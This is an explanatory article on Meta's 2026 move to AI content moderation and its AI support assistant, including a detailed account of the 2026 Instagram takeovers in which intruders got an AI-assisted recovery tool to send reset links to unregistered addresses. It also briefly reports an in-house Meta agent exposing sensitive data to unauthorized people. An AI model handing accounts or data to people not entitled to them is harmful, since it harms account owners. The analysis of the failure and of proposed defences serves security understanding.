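# Meta's AI Support Assistant and its shift of content moderation to AI, from March 2026

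## Facebook and Instagram moderation before March 2026, and what Meta announced

On 19 March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began releasing an AI assistant worldwide to help users with account problems such as lost passwords. The same day it announced that AI would take over much of its content enforcement, which means finding posts, advertisements and accounts that break its rules and removing, restricting or banning them. Meta (2026) wrote in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that the change would happen "over the next few years" and that it would rely less on third-party vendors, whose employees review content. Meta said people would still design and oversee the AI systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals from users whose accounts it had closed and reports to law enforcement.

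Meta described the new technology only as "more advanced AI systems". According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the tools being tested were based on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from very large amounts of text, and often images, and can apply written instructions to new material. Meta said in a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that a system would make real enforcement decisions only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods in tests. The rules would not change, and users could still report content and appeal.

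### How a post moved through the older system

When Facebook began reviewing content in the 2000s, it acted only on what users reported (King and Gotimer, 2020, *How We Review Content*). It later added software to detect violations, and by the early 2020s most of those it removed had been found by software before any user reported them.

Meta based its moderation on the Community Standards, its written rules on what people may post. The quickest check compared new uploads with files the company already knew to be illegal or forbidden, such as child abuse images and terrorist propaganda. Software turned each photo or video into a short code called a hash. Identical files produce the same hash, and some methods also give similar hashes to slightly different files. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Davis and Rosen, 2019) described two of Facebook's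 tools, PDQ for photos and TMK+PDQF for video. Microsoft's older PhotoDNA is a similar tool. Companies can share hashes without sharing the files, so when one company finds a propaganda video, it can help others remove it. However, hash matching cannot detect material that nobody has already identified.

Classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples, scored new material for one type of violation each. One might estimate the likelihood that a post contained hate speech, and another might detect nudity in photos. A separate system then used the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people saw it, or send it to a human reviewer, as Meta explained in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). A new classifier often had low confidence at first. Reviewers made the final decision in those cases, and the classifier learned from thousands of their decisions.

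Meta gave an example of what was difficult for this technology. One image carries a false headline about public health, and a second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top. A third looks almost the same, but two small wording changes make its headline true. A person sees at once that only the first two should be removed. Software removes the accurate image if it treats near-copies too strictly, and misses the screenshot if it is too lenient.

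User reports were a second source of suspect posts. Facebook's software ranked items from both sources by how fast they were spreading, how much harm they might do and how likely they were to break a rule, rather than by order of arrival. A human reviewer might therefore never see a report about a minor violation that few people were viewing.

Each item that did reach a person went into a reviewer's queue. Silver (2018), a Facebook vice president, explained in *Hard Questions* that the system routed reports by language or type of violation. A post in Tagalog went to someone who read Tagalog, while a nude photo could go to a reviewer anywhere. Reviewers might also see the surrounding comments when a decision depended on context, since a racial slur, for example, may be an attack from one person and a form of self-empowerment from another. They could pass hard cases to specialists, and auditors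 rechecked a sample of their decisions every week.

A user who disagreed with the outcome could appeal, and reviewers handled the appeals. In 2020, King and Gotimer wrote that reviewers would spend more of their time on appeals. A small number of disputes went to the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that reviews selected moderation decisions and makes recommendations.

### What Meta had already automated

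Facebook had relied mainly on software to moderate spam for years before August 2020, when King and Gotimer announced that it would do the same for all types of violation. Software would remove more posts by itself when a violation was extremely likely. The pandemic had already forced a similar experiment in March 2020, when Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent their reviewers home. The companies feared privacy breaches if people reviewed content there, so they relied on automated screening instead. All three conceded that software alone would remove too much, according to Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a study from New York University's Stern business school.

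When Facebook first published figures on hate speech, its automated systems had found 23.6% of the posts it removed before any user reported them. Facebook (2021) reported that the share was over 97% by October 2021. This proactive detection rate covers only the posts that the company removed, so a system could score 97% and still miss most of the hate speech on the platform. Facebook acknowledged that the rate leaves out whatever its systems miss.

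### The reviewers and their employers

In July 2018 Facebook had 7,500 content reviewers, a mix of its own employees, contractors and staff of partner companies. By the end of that year it had about 15,000. Barrett found in 2020 that vendors employed the overwhelming majority of them. Some worked in the United States and others in countries such as the Philippines, India, Ireland, Latvia and Kenya. On a January 2022 page about its review teams, Meta wrote that partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers, who worked at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages. The consulting firm Accenture was one of the vendors.

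Companies outsourced moderation partly to save money, since contract reviewers did not get Silicon Valley pay or benefits. Vendors could also hire quickly, and the platform did not have to lay anyone off when demand fell. Sarah Roberts, a scholar of content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued to Barrett that outsourcing gave the companies "plausible deniability" over a job that was critical to their business. Barrett wanted Facebook to end outsourcing, hire reviewers directly and double their number.

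The case for more reviewers rested partly on the volume of flagged content. Users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had conceded in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that this meant 300,000 mistakes a day. That figure is rough because it assumes that people judged every flagged item, but the error rate Zuckerberg gave still means that the human system Meta now proposes to replace often made mistakes.

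### False positives, precision, recall and prevalence

Whether AI moderates better depends on which mistakes one counts. Suppose users publish 1,000 posts and 20 of them break the rules. A system removes 15 posts, and 12 of those are real violations.

| | Breaks the rules | Follows the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Left up | 8 | 977 | 985 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

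The three harmless posts the system removed are false positives, and the eight violations it left up are false negatives. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is 12 of 15, or 80%. Recall, the share of all violations that the system caught, is 12 of 20, or 60%. The share of all decisions that were correct is not very informative. The system got 989 of the 1,000 posts right, or 98.9%, but a system that removed nothing would have scored 98%.

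Raising precision tends to lower recall, and vice versa. If the system acted only when it was nearly certain, it might remove just eight posts, all of them violations. Precision would rise to 100%, but recall would fall to 40%. Meta moved in this direction in early 2025, when it began requiring more confidence before removing content, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

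To estimate precision, Meta samples the content it has acted on and has people label each item again. Two people may label the same item, with a third to break a tie, according to Meta's page *Precision*. Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, which its page *False Positive Volume* defines separately because precision can be high even when there are many mistakes. For example, at 99% precision, 100 million removals would include a million errors.

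Recall is harder to estimate because the sample has to come from everything people post, and violations are so rare that even a very large sample may contain only a handful. *Sharing results*, Meta's guide to its regular enforcement report, lists five measures, none of which is recall: prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive share, the amount appealed and the amount restored.

Prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that were views of violating content, comes closest to filling the gap. Facebook (2019) compared measuring it to testing air for a pollutant. The company samples what people saw and labels how much of it violated the rules. Suppose the 1,000 posts above drew 100,000 views in all, and nobody saw the 12 removed posts before they came down. If the eight missed violations drew ten views each, prevalence is 80 in 100,000, or 0.08%. If one of the eight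 instead drew 5,000 of the 100,000 views, prevalence is about 5%, although precision and recall stay the same.

Speed also matters because the views a post collects before its removal count too. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, or seven to eight views in every 10,000.

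### Timeline, May 2025 to November 2026

Meta had been testing LLMs for at least ten months before the March announcement. Within about three months of the announcement, the shift was much further along than "the next few years" might suggest.

- 29 May 2025: Meta disclosed that it was testing LLMs on its Community Standards and that they were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas". It already used them to clear some harmless posts from reviewers' queues.
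- 4 December 2025: Meta opened a central support hub and previewed the AI assistant, then in testing on Facebook, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025).
- 11 December 2025: In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) Meta said that LLMs had beaten its existing automation and human review at detecting celebrity impersonation. It planned to move to such models over several years. It also published its first worldwide precision figures.
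- 19 March 2026: Meta launched the assistant and announced the shift in enforcement. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that it was beginning to deploy the new systems.
- April and May 2026: Intruders hijacked Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted recovery tool, about 20,000 of them by the count in Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).
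- June 2026: The *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests, with nine in ten planned for certain content types by the end of the year, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).
- 22 July 2026: Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that users who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.
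- October 2026: Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally. Two days later Meta wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, and blamed its automated protections, as Wallace (2026) recounts in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*.
- 25 November 2026: *The Guardian* published complaints from Meta employees that the AI systems missed nuance and removed legitimate posts. Meta replied that its systems made fewer mistakes than people, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

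The "half" and "nine in ten" figures from June 2026 are shares of review requests, each of which is a single item sent to a person for a decision. The Social Media Today headline wrongly describes them as shares of staff. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, from May 2025, also gave a figure of 90%, but it referred to the checks for privacy and other risks that Meta runs on new product features before releasing them.

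## How the Meta AI Support Assistant works

Before the assistant, people who lost access to a Facebook or Instagram account often could not reach anyone at Meta, and some complained to their state government instead. In March 2024 the attorneys general of 40 US states and the District of Columbia sent Meta a joint letter, *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), mainly about account takeovers, in which an intruder gets into an account and changes the password to lock out the owner. New York's office received 73 such complaints about Meta's platforms in 2019. The number had risen to 783 by the end of 2023, and another 128 arrived in January 2024. Between 2022 and 2023 complaints rose by 740% in Vermont, 330% in North Carolina, 270% in Pennsylvania and 256% in Illinois.

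The complaint figures show more and more people asking state officials for help with a private company's product. The attorneys general objected, writing that they refused to act as Meta's customer service representatives. Complaints are only a rough guide to the number of takeovers, however, and a small state like Vermont can record a large percentage rise from a low base.

The attorneys general quoted several of the complaints. In one, a hacker took over a business owner's account in April 2023 and ran inappropriate advertisements, so Meta suspended the account. The owner sent identification and a completed form to Facebook but got no reply. Takeovers can lead to bans because the intruder breaks the rules under the owner's name. Another user had spent two years writing letters, phoning and filing appeals over a disabled account. The attorneys general noted that complaints had risen around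 the time Meta laid off about 11,000 employees in November 2022, but acknowledged that they could not be certain the two were connected. They asked Meta to invest substantially more in preventing takeovers and responding to victims.

### Paid support and the December 2025 preview

By then, Meta was selling access to support. Its Meta Verified subscription, launched in 2023, combined a verified badge with protection against impersonators and contact with support agents. Businesses had four plans to choose from. When Meta (2024) introduced them in India, it explained that the cheapest offered support by chat or email, while higher plans added call-backs and monitored the customer's case.

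During a wave of mistaken bans in mid-2025, some paying subscribers said Meta's agents gave them little or no help, according to *Meta users say paying for Verified support has been useless* (Perez, 2025). Slashdot relayed a BBC report from that summer that users could speak to a person only if they paid. Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system*, from December 2025, described the subscription as the most reliable route to live help, although many users found that the chat agents could not solve complex problems. Some people had got better results by suing Meta in small claims court. On its subscription page, Meta now warns that round-the-clock email and chat with agents may not be available to every subscriber.

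When it previewed the assistant in December 2025, Meta acknowledged that its support had not always met expectations. The support hub it opened that month let users report account problems and search for answers with AI. Engadget pointed out that a hub inside the app is not much use to someone who cannot log in. Meta directed those users to a separate recovery page on the web. It had also improved the recovery process by making its software better at recognising a person's usual device and locations, and by letting users record a selfie video as further proof of identity. The assistant was at an early stage and open only to some Facebook users, and Engadget could not establish whether it would ever connect them to a Meta employee.

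### What a user can ask it to do

Users can find the assistant under Help & Settings on Facebook, under Settings and Activity, then More Info and Support, on Instagram, and in the Help Centers on the web. Only the user can start a chat, according to Meta's *Customer support* page, so an unexpected message from "Meta support" is probably a scam.

The user describes the problem in ordinary words. The assistant then gives information, guides the user through the steps or, if the user wants, makes the change itself. It draws on details of the user's account, device and recent activity. At launch it could take these actions on Facebook:

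- **Reports:** file a report about a scam, an impersonator or a harmful post, and show the user what happened to it.
- **Removed posts:** explain why Meta took a post down, set out the options for appeal and track an appeal. A sample screen on Meta's page shows the explanation next to a button for requesting a review.
- **Privacy and profile:** change privacy controls, notification preferences, contact information and profile settings.
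- **Security:** reset a password or set up two-factor authentication, which requires a code as well as a password at login.

On Instagram, the assistant could answer questions from the start, but Meta said the actions would come in "the future", and the product page lists them as "coming soon".

Submitting a report or requesting a review through the assistant only starts a process handled elsewhere at Meta. Meta does not list deciding appeals or lifting bans among the assistant's functions. Neither the launch announcement nor the product page mentions a way to transfer a conversation to a human agent, which Engadget had wondered about in December.

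### Countries, devices and languages

Early coverage, such as Business Today's *Meta brings AI support assistant for faster Facebook and Instagram fixes* (2026), described a global rollout. On the afternoon of 20 March, a day after the launch, Meta amended its announcement to specify that the assistant was going to the countries and territories where Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot, was already available in the Facebook and Instagram apps. Meta left the word "globally" in the summary at the top. The rollout covered iPhones, Android phones and the desktop Help Center, in all the languages in which Facebook and Instagram offer support.

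Meta released help with logging in separately and on a much smaller scale. It began with "select cases" in the United States and Canada, without specifying which cases, and said it would soon add more countries and more kinds of access problems. (Business Today mentioned only the United States.) Elsewhere, the assistant launched as a tool for people who could already get into their accounts, unlike those whose complaints the attorneys general had quoted in 2024.

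### Giving advice and changing accounts

Meta's assistant is an agent as well as a chatbot, meaning that it has permission to make some account changes itself. A chatbot that only gives advice can do limited damage, because a wrong answer doesn't change the account unless the user acts on it.

Meta's launch material does not describe the assistant's internal design, but agents built on LLMs generally work the same way. The model reads the user's message and chooses from a fixed set of operations, such as resetting a password or changing an email address. It then writes a request in a set format with the necessary details. Ordinary software makes the change and returns the result, which the model reports to the user.

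The safety of this arrangement depends largely on what the ordinary software checks before it makes the change. The model should not be the only safeguard, because anything a user types can influence what it does next. An intruder might pose as the account's owner, invent an emergency or write a message that looks like an instruction from Meta. Even a model that almost always refuses may comply once in a thousand attempts, and an intruder can keep trying. Ordinary code applies the same check however persuasive the message is.

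For a password reset, such code should confirm that the person is logged in to the account or has proved ownership in some other way. It should send reset codes only to an email address or phone number the owner has already registered. It can also limit the number of attempts and alert the owner of any change through the old contact details. The Decoder reported that the Instagram hijackings of April and May 2026 happened because Meta's recovery tool never checked whether the email address a person supplied belonged to the account.

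Some of the assistant's functions need more checking than others. A false scam report wastes some effort, and a user can easily reverse a change to notification settings. Changing contact information is far more sensitive, because whoever controls the registered email address can usually reset the password.

Locked-out users are the hardest case because they have to prove ownership from scratch, whereas someone already logged in has given a password and perhaps a code. If an intruder has replaced the email address and phone number, the account's details may match the intruder better than the owner. Device recognition and selfie videos give Meta other evidence of ownership. The difficulty may explain why Meta began login help with a few cases in two countries, although it gave no reason.

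### Meta's evidence that it works

One of the two facts Meta gave about the assistant's performance at launch was that it responds "typically in under five seconds". This measures how long a user waits for a reply, not whether the reply is useful. Meta compared the speed with searching a help center or outside websites, which is easy to beat. The time to a solution would be a more useful measure, because the complaints in the 2024 letter were about problems that had gone unsolved for months or years.

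Meta also said that most people who gave feedback reported a positive experience. It did not publish the size of that majority or the share of users who gave feedback. If 1,000 people used the assistant, 100 rated it and 60 of those ratings were positive, Meta's statement would be true, but the share of all users who were satisfied could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the 900 who gave no rating. A person might also give a clear and polite answer a good rating and later discover that the problem remains.

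Neither figure gives the share of problems the assistant solved. Meta also did not report how often people came back with the same problem, or how often the assistant made a change the account's owner did not want. Meta would need to report figures for locked-out users separately, because success on many easy questions about notifications could hide a poor record on account recovery.

The December preview gave somewhat firmer numbers, but they concern Meta's wider security work. Meta said the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada during 2025. A 30% relative increase could be a rise from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%, so without the starting point, nobody outside Meta can tell whether most victims now get their accounts back. Meta also said new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, which would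 reduce the need for support, but it gave no counts. Both figures predate the assistant's wide release, so they are not evidence that it works.

In August 2026, Meta extended AI support to developers, the programmers and companies that build software on its platforms. Lieberman (2026), in *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support*, announced that an AI assistant had become their main source of help. Developers had previously searched through documentation or filed a ticket and waited. The assistant uses Meta's technical documentation to answer questions about account setup, errors in Meta's programming tools, and compliance matters such as business verification and Meta's review of new apps. All the examples in the announcement are of advice, such as why an app might be stuck in review, and none involves changing a developer's account. Meta expected every developer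 to have the assistant by mid-September.

Lieberman said an earlier version for business messaging had brought "considerable increases" in the share of apps that passed review at the first attempt and in completed business verifications, but gave no numbers. Even with numbers, the app review result would be hard to interpret, because it concerns developers who used the assistant, and they may already have been more careful than the rest.

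### What users found

Most public accounts of Meta's AI support come from people it failed, since users who reset a password without trouble have little reason to contact a reporter. These accounts cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, but they show what happens when the software cannot solve a problem.

Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. She could reach only AI chatbots, which did not resolve the matter, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, hoping to reach a person. Instead, another chatbot told her she had reached her limit of support interactions and closed her ticket, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which cites a CBC News report. Meta has not said publicly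 which rule she broke, so it is unclear whether her ban was a mistake. When The Canadian Press asked about the case, Meta pointed to its support announcement, including the March update about the assistant. According to Notebookcheck, the Oversight Board had criticised Meta Verified in June, finding that it advertised round-the-clock support but gave suspended users nothing useful.

In late April 2026, Meta's AI flagged three job listings as fraudulent and suspended the Facebook page of Gazeta de Vargem Grande, a small Brazilian newspaper with 45,000 followers on the site. Meta's support system had resolved two similar suspensions for the paper before. This time the editors could not reach anyone, so they sued, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. On 26 May a judge gave Meta five days to restore the page or pay a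 fine of 500 reais (about $97) a day, but the page was still offline weeks later.

The same article describes the journalist Emília Bizzotto, whose Instagram account Meta suspended twice after someone hacked it and allegedly used it to distribute illegal content. The 2024 letter described the same sequence of a takeover followed by a ban. Bizzotto got the account back on 6 July 2026, after a long court battle and inquiries from the magazine. Meta told LatAm Journalism Review that it does not comment on ongoing cases.

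Massachusetts was among the states that signed the 2024 letter. Its attorney general's office confirmed in 2026 that complaints about lockouts had increased, according to Boston 25 News' *Back in Business*. Many users who contacted the station said Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation.

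## The Instagram account takeovers of April and May 2026

From 17 April to 31 May 2026, intruders got into other people's Instagram accounts through High Touch Support (HTS), a tool Meta had built for users locked out of their own accounts. An early report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, blamed a support chatbot that did what hackers asked, while Meta blamed a fault in the software around the chatbot.

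Meta explained the takeovers in letters to state authorities, including its *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June. A locked-out user could ask HTS to email a password reset link. The system should have refused if the address the person gave differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it did not check properly and sent links to addresses that had no previous connection with the account. Anyone who received such a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA).

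The intruders took over accounts one at a time. Krebs on Security (2026), a cybersecurity news site, cited a security blog's report that nobody had breached a back-end database.

### How many accounts

Meta told Maine that the takeovers affected 20,225 people, including 30 Maine residents, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta discovered the problem 44 days after the takeovers began, so intruders entered an average of up to 460 accounts a day. In March, Meta had said that its newer AI could spot account takeovers.

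Meta counted an account if it had no 2FA, someone had reset its password through HTS, and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Some of the people who reset passwords may have been the real owners, so Meta described its Nebraska count of 37 users as an upper bound. SecurityWeek explained that the total of 20,225 could be too high for the same reason. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reported the total as "at least 20,225", although it was a maximum.

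The upper bound covers only Instagram accounts that intruders entered by this route. It excludes people whose passwords an intruder reset but whose 2FA blocked the login, and everyone who had exchanged private messages with a victim.

The start date is also uncertain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media's report that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March. If that is correct, either the discussion began weeks before the takeovers or Meta's investigation missed the earliest takeovers.

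Meta has not made clear whether 20,225 is a national or a worldwide total, and the Maine form describes it only as the "total number of persons affected". It probably includes people in other countries. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million people and 67 reported victims, or roughly 20 per million. At that rate the whole United States would have fewer than 7,000 victims, about a third of the total. Two small states are a weak basis for an estimate, especially if the hackers favoured accounts whose owners live elsewhere. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treated all the victims as Americans but gave no evidence.

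### Whose accounts, and what was in them

The hacked accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and that of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Both briefly displayed pro-Iranian images and messages. According to MacRumors (2026), hackers also took over the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the security researcher and former Meta employee Jane Manchun Wong, and the developer Albert Renshaw, who owned the username @albert.

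Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that the intruders used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The account is the best-known example of the takeovers, but it may have been hacked in a different incident.

Renshaw's username suggests a commercial motive. Short usernames from Instagram's early days are collectors' items, and the hackers claimed the ones they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars. On Telegram they advertised usernames that were common first names or the names of countries. Thieves previously had to trick the owner or bribe someone at a phone company to get such names.

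An intruder could have seen the owner's email address, phone number, date of birth, private messages, activity history, posts and profile details. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June and addressed to affected users, added that intruders might also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account. Meta said it had alerted the owners of any affected connected accounts.

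### Whether two-factor authentication failed

Quartz (2026) reported that the flaw let attackers bypass 2FA. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that changing the email address let attackers complete 2FA. Meta wrote in its letter that intruders could log in only where 2FA was off, which contradicts both accounts.

The hackers who released a video of the method agreed with Meta, saying the method had failed on every account with 2FA. They had little reason to play down their own success. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of 2FA Instagram offers, would probably have stopped them.

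The early reports may have confused the reset code with a 2FA code. In the video, the system sent a one-time code to the intruder's email address during the reset, which proved only that the intruder could read that inbox. A 2FA code sent by text message goes to the owner's phone, so a new email address does not redirect it.

Meta also described the password reset as coming before the 2FA check at login. An intruder could apparently change the password of an account with 2FA and still not be able to log in. The owner's old password would then stop working, which could easily look like a successful takeover.

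### The chatbot or the code behind it

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots can be persuaded and tricked, just as human support staff can. The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Its spokesperson said some internal checks had failed but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself", according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*.

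Meta is probably right about the mechanism. In the exchange that 404 Media published, the hacker didn't tell an elaborate story or try to override the chatbot's instructions. A real owner with a new email address might have made the same request. A language model cannot determine which address belongs to an account unless other software supplies that information. An ordinary web form without the same check would have sent the same links, and making the model harder to manipulate would not have added the check.

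Even so, it is odd to say that the tool worked properly when it was meant to return accounts to their owners and gave some to strangers. Meta could say this only by treating the address check as separate from the tool, although the same letter said the vulnerability was in "an AI-assisted account recovery system".

The reporters' explanation better accounts for why the takeovers were so easy and widespread. No employee had to approve each request, so nobody could notice how many people were asking for links to be sent to unfamiliar addresses. It is less certain that human agents would have done better, since Goldin pointed out that people can talk them into granting access too.

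Karl Bode argued in Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) that Meta had rushed the chatbot out without basic testing. Meta has not described how it tested HTS, so the charge is unproven. But asking for a link to be sent to the wrong address is one of the simplest tests of a recovery tool, and either Meta did not run it or the check broke later without anyone noticing.

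### HTS and the assistant launched in March

404 Media, Gizmodo and The Next Web all identified the chatbot as the Meta AI support assistant released in March. This Week in Security published screenshots that also showed the assistant. In its notices, however, Meta referred to HTS or "the tool" and did not explain how that tool was related to the assistant.

The assistant could not yet change Instagram accounts at launch, so HTS may have been either the limited login help that Meta released alongside it or a separate recovery system that users reached through the assistant's chat window. Both explanations fit the screenshots and Meta's letter. The takeovers are therefore evidence about account recovery, the riskiest part of Meta's AI support, and not about functions such as explaining why a post came down.

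### What the software should have checked

Meta had apparently put the address check in the right place, in ordinary code outside the language model. The code failed, and the system sent the link anyway. A safer system would send the link only after the check found a match, so that a bug would lock out some real owners instead of letting strangers in.

Meta could also have had the model pass on only the account name and let ordinary code look up the address, so that the model never chose where a reset link went. As a second defence, a simple alarm could have alerted Meta's engineers to the first reset link sent to an unregistered address, since there should never be any.

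An owner who has lost access to the registered email address would still need a separate route with stronger proof of identity, such as a selfie video. The system could then delay the change to give the real owner time to object. Engadget reported that the chatbot appeared to rely on a person's physical location, which is weak evidence because people can disguise their location and many others live near the owner.

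Exactly what the system changed is also unclear. Journalists who described the hackers' video said the chatbot had linked a new email address to the account and then sent a code to that address. Meta mentioned only a reset link sent to an address that was not on the account. If the journalists are right, checking the address against the account just before sending the link would not be enough, because the intruder's address would already be registered. The software would have to require proof of ownership before adding any address.

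An expert quoted in CPO Magazine said the incident illustrated the problem of authorization for AI agents, or controlling what an agent may do and on whose behalf. Meta had already had trouble with this. According to Tangermann, The Information reported in March that one of the company's in-house agents had exposed sensitive user data to people not authorized to see it.

### Meta's response and the legal aftermath

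Meta said it disabled HTS on 31 May, the day it discovered the takeovers, and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It put all potentially affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It also began a review of similar recovery processes across its platforms.

On 1 June Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the issue was resolved. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Next Web. Those reports do not prove that the flaw was still open. Some owners may have been slow to notice an earlier takeover, and others may have run into Meta's new security check. The channel members were selling stolen usernames and may have had reasons to exaggerate.

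MacRumors reported that some victims could not recover their accounts through the AI or find a way to reach a person. Users who complained to the attorneys general before 2024 had faced the same difficulty, but this time one of Meta's own recovery tools had let the intruder in.

In its letter of 5 June, Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching HTS. By 12 June it was telling users that it had fixed the bug and turned the tool off. Meta does not appear to have announced the tool's return by early December 2026. The wider support assistant remained in use, and Meta was still referring journalists to it in the autumn.

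Meta sent users a formal notice after its first security emails. The copy it filed in California is dated 12 June, while the Maine listing gives 19 June as the notification date, nearly three weeks after the discovery. Meta did not offer Maine victims identity theft protection. The notice advised users to turn on 2FA and check their account settings for changed email addresses and phone numbers.

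Besides Maine and Nebraska, Meta notified the attorneys general of California and Vermont. Lawyers began looking for possible claimants in June, and Class Action U's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach* was one of the pages aimed at such claimants. By early December, there was no sign of a public lawsuit, a regulator's penalty or a legislative inquiry over the takeovers. State authorities do not always announce investigations when they begin, so one could be under way in private.

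## The 2025 rule changes that the AI systems now enforce

The AI systems that Meta announced in March 2026 apply rules that the company loosened 14 months earlier. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, a video he posted on 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time to "get back to our roots around free expression". Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "limiting legitimate political debate and censoring too much trivial content".

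Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States, permitted more hostile speech about groups of people, and largely stopped using software to search for lesser violations. It also resumed recommending posts about politics and current events, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* explained that the new hate speech rules applied worldwide at once, while the other main changes began in the United States. The center (CCDH) is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation.

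### Community Notes instead of fact-checkers

Until 2025, independent organisations rated the accuracy of posts in the United States, and Facebook showed posts rated false to fewer people. Meta replaced this system with Community Notes, short corrections or explanations that users write and other users rate. Meta began testing the notes in early 2025 and soon extended them to short videos and to replies on Threads, its text-based network.

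This changed content enforcement less than the other measures did, because a false claim by itself usually broke no Community Standard and so most such posts had never come up for removal. The effect on users is hard to measure for the same reason. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee in May 2026 that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation of the kind it gives for bullying, so its enforcement reports cannot show whether Americans saw more false claims after the fact-checkers left.

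### What the hate speech rule now permits

Meta renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and rewrote much of it. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page includes a log of the changes, and the version online in November 2026 still had the 2025 wording. Meta deleted these items from its list of banned attacks on people for their race, religion, sex and similar characteristics:

- statements of hatred or dismissal, such as "I hate" or "I don't respect" a group
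- claims that one group is better than another, for example that men are superior to women
- claims that a group does not exist
- descriptions of women as household objects, or of transgender people as "it"

Meta also added explicit permission for users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. The new rules let users argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and for keeping gay people out of the same jobs if the argument is based on religious belief. Meta still bans slurs, Holocaust denial, comparisons of ethnic groups to animals, and claims that everyone in a group is a terrorist or sexual predator.

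The new text's introduction still lists "expressions of contempt or disgust" among the things Meta removes, but the detailed list below it now mentions only statements that a group makes someone sick. Anyone applying the public text to a post such as "I despise Catholics" has to decide which passage to follow.

Meta also cut a sentence saying that hate speech creates intimidation and exclusion and sometimes promotes offline violence. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, wrote that Meta had removed every mention of offline violence, but the phrase remains in the definition of harmful stereotypes. Critics in Tech Policy Press objected that deleting the sentence did not change the evidence from Myanmar and Ethiopia that hate speech often precedes mass violence.

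A narrower rule changes Meta's statistics as well as what users may post. If software removes a post that says "I hate" some group, Meta may now have to count the removal as a false positive, when it once counted it as correct. Prevalence covers only views of content that breaks the current rules, so the prevalence of hateful conduct would fall even if users saw the same posts as before.

### Fewer searches for lesser violations

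Before January 2025, Meta used its classifiers to look for every type of violation. Afterwards it concentrated them on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud, and relied more on user reports for the rest. Platformer wrote that this might prove the most important change. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Oren Segal of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, later quoted the remark in Israel National News.

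Software can remove a post before anyone sees it, but a report requires at least one person to see the post and object. The target of an insult may well report it, but perhaps nobody will if someone posts the same insult in a group whose members all agree with it.

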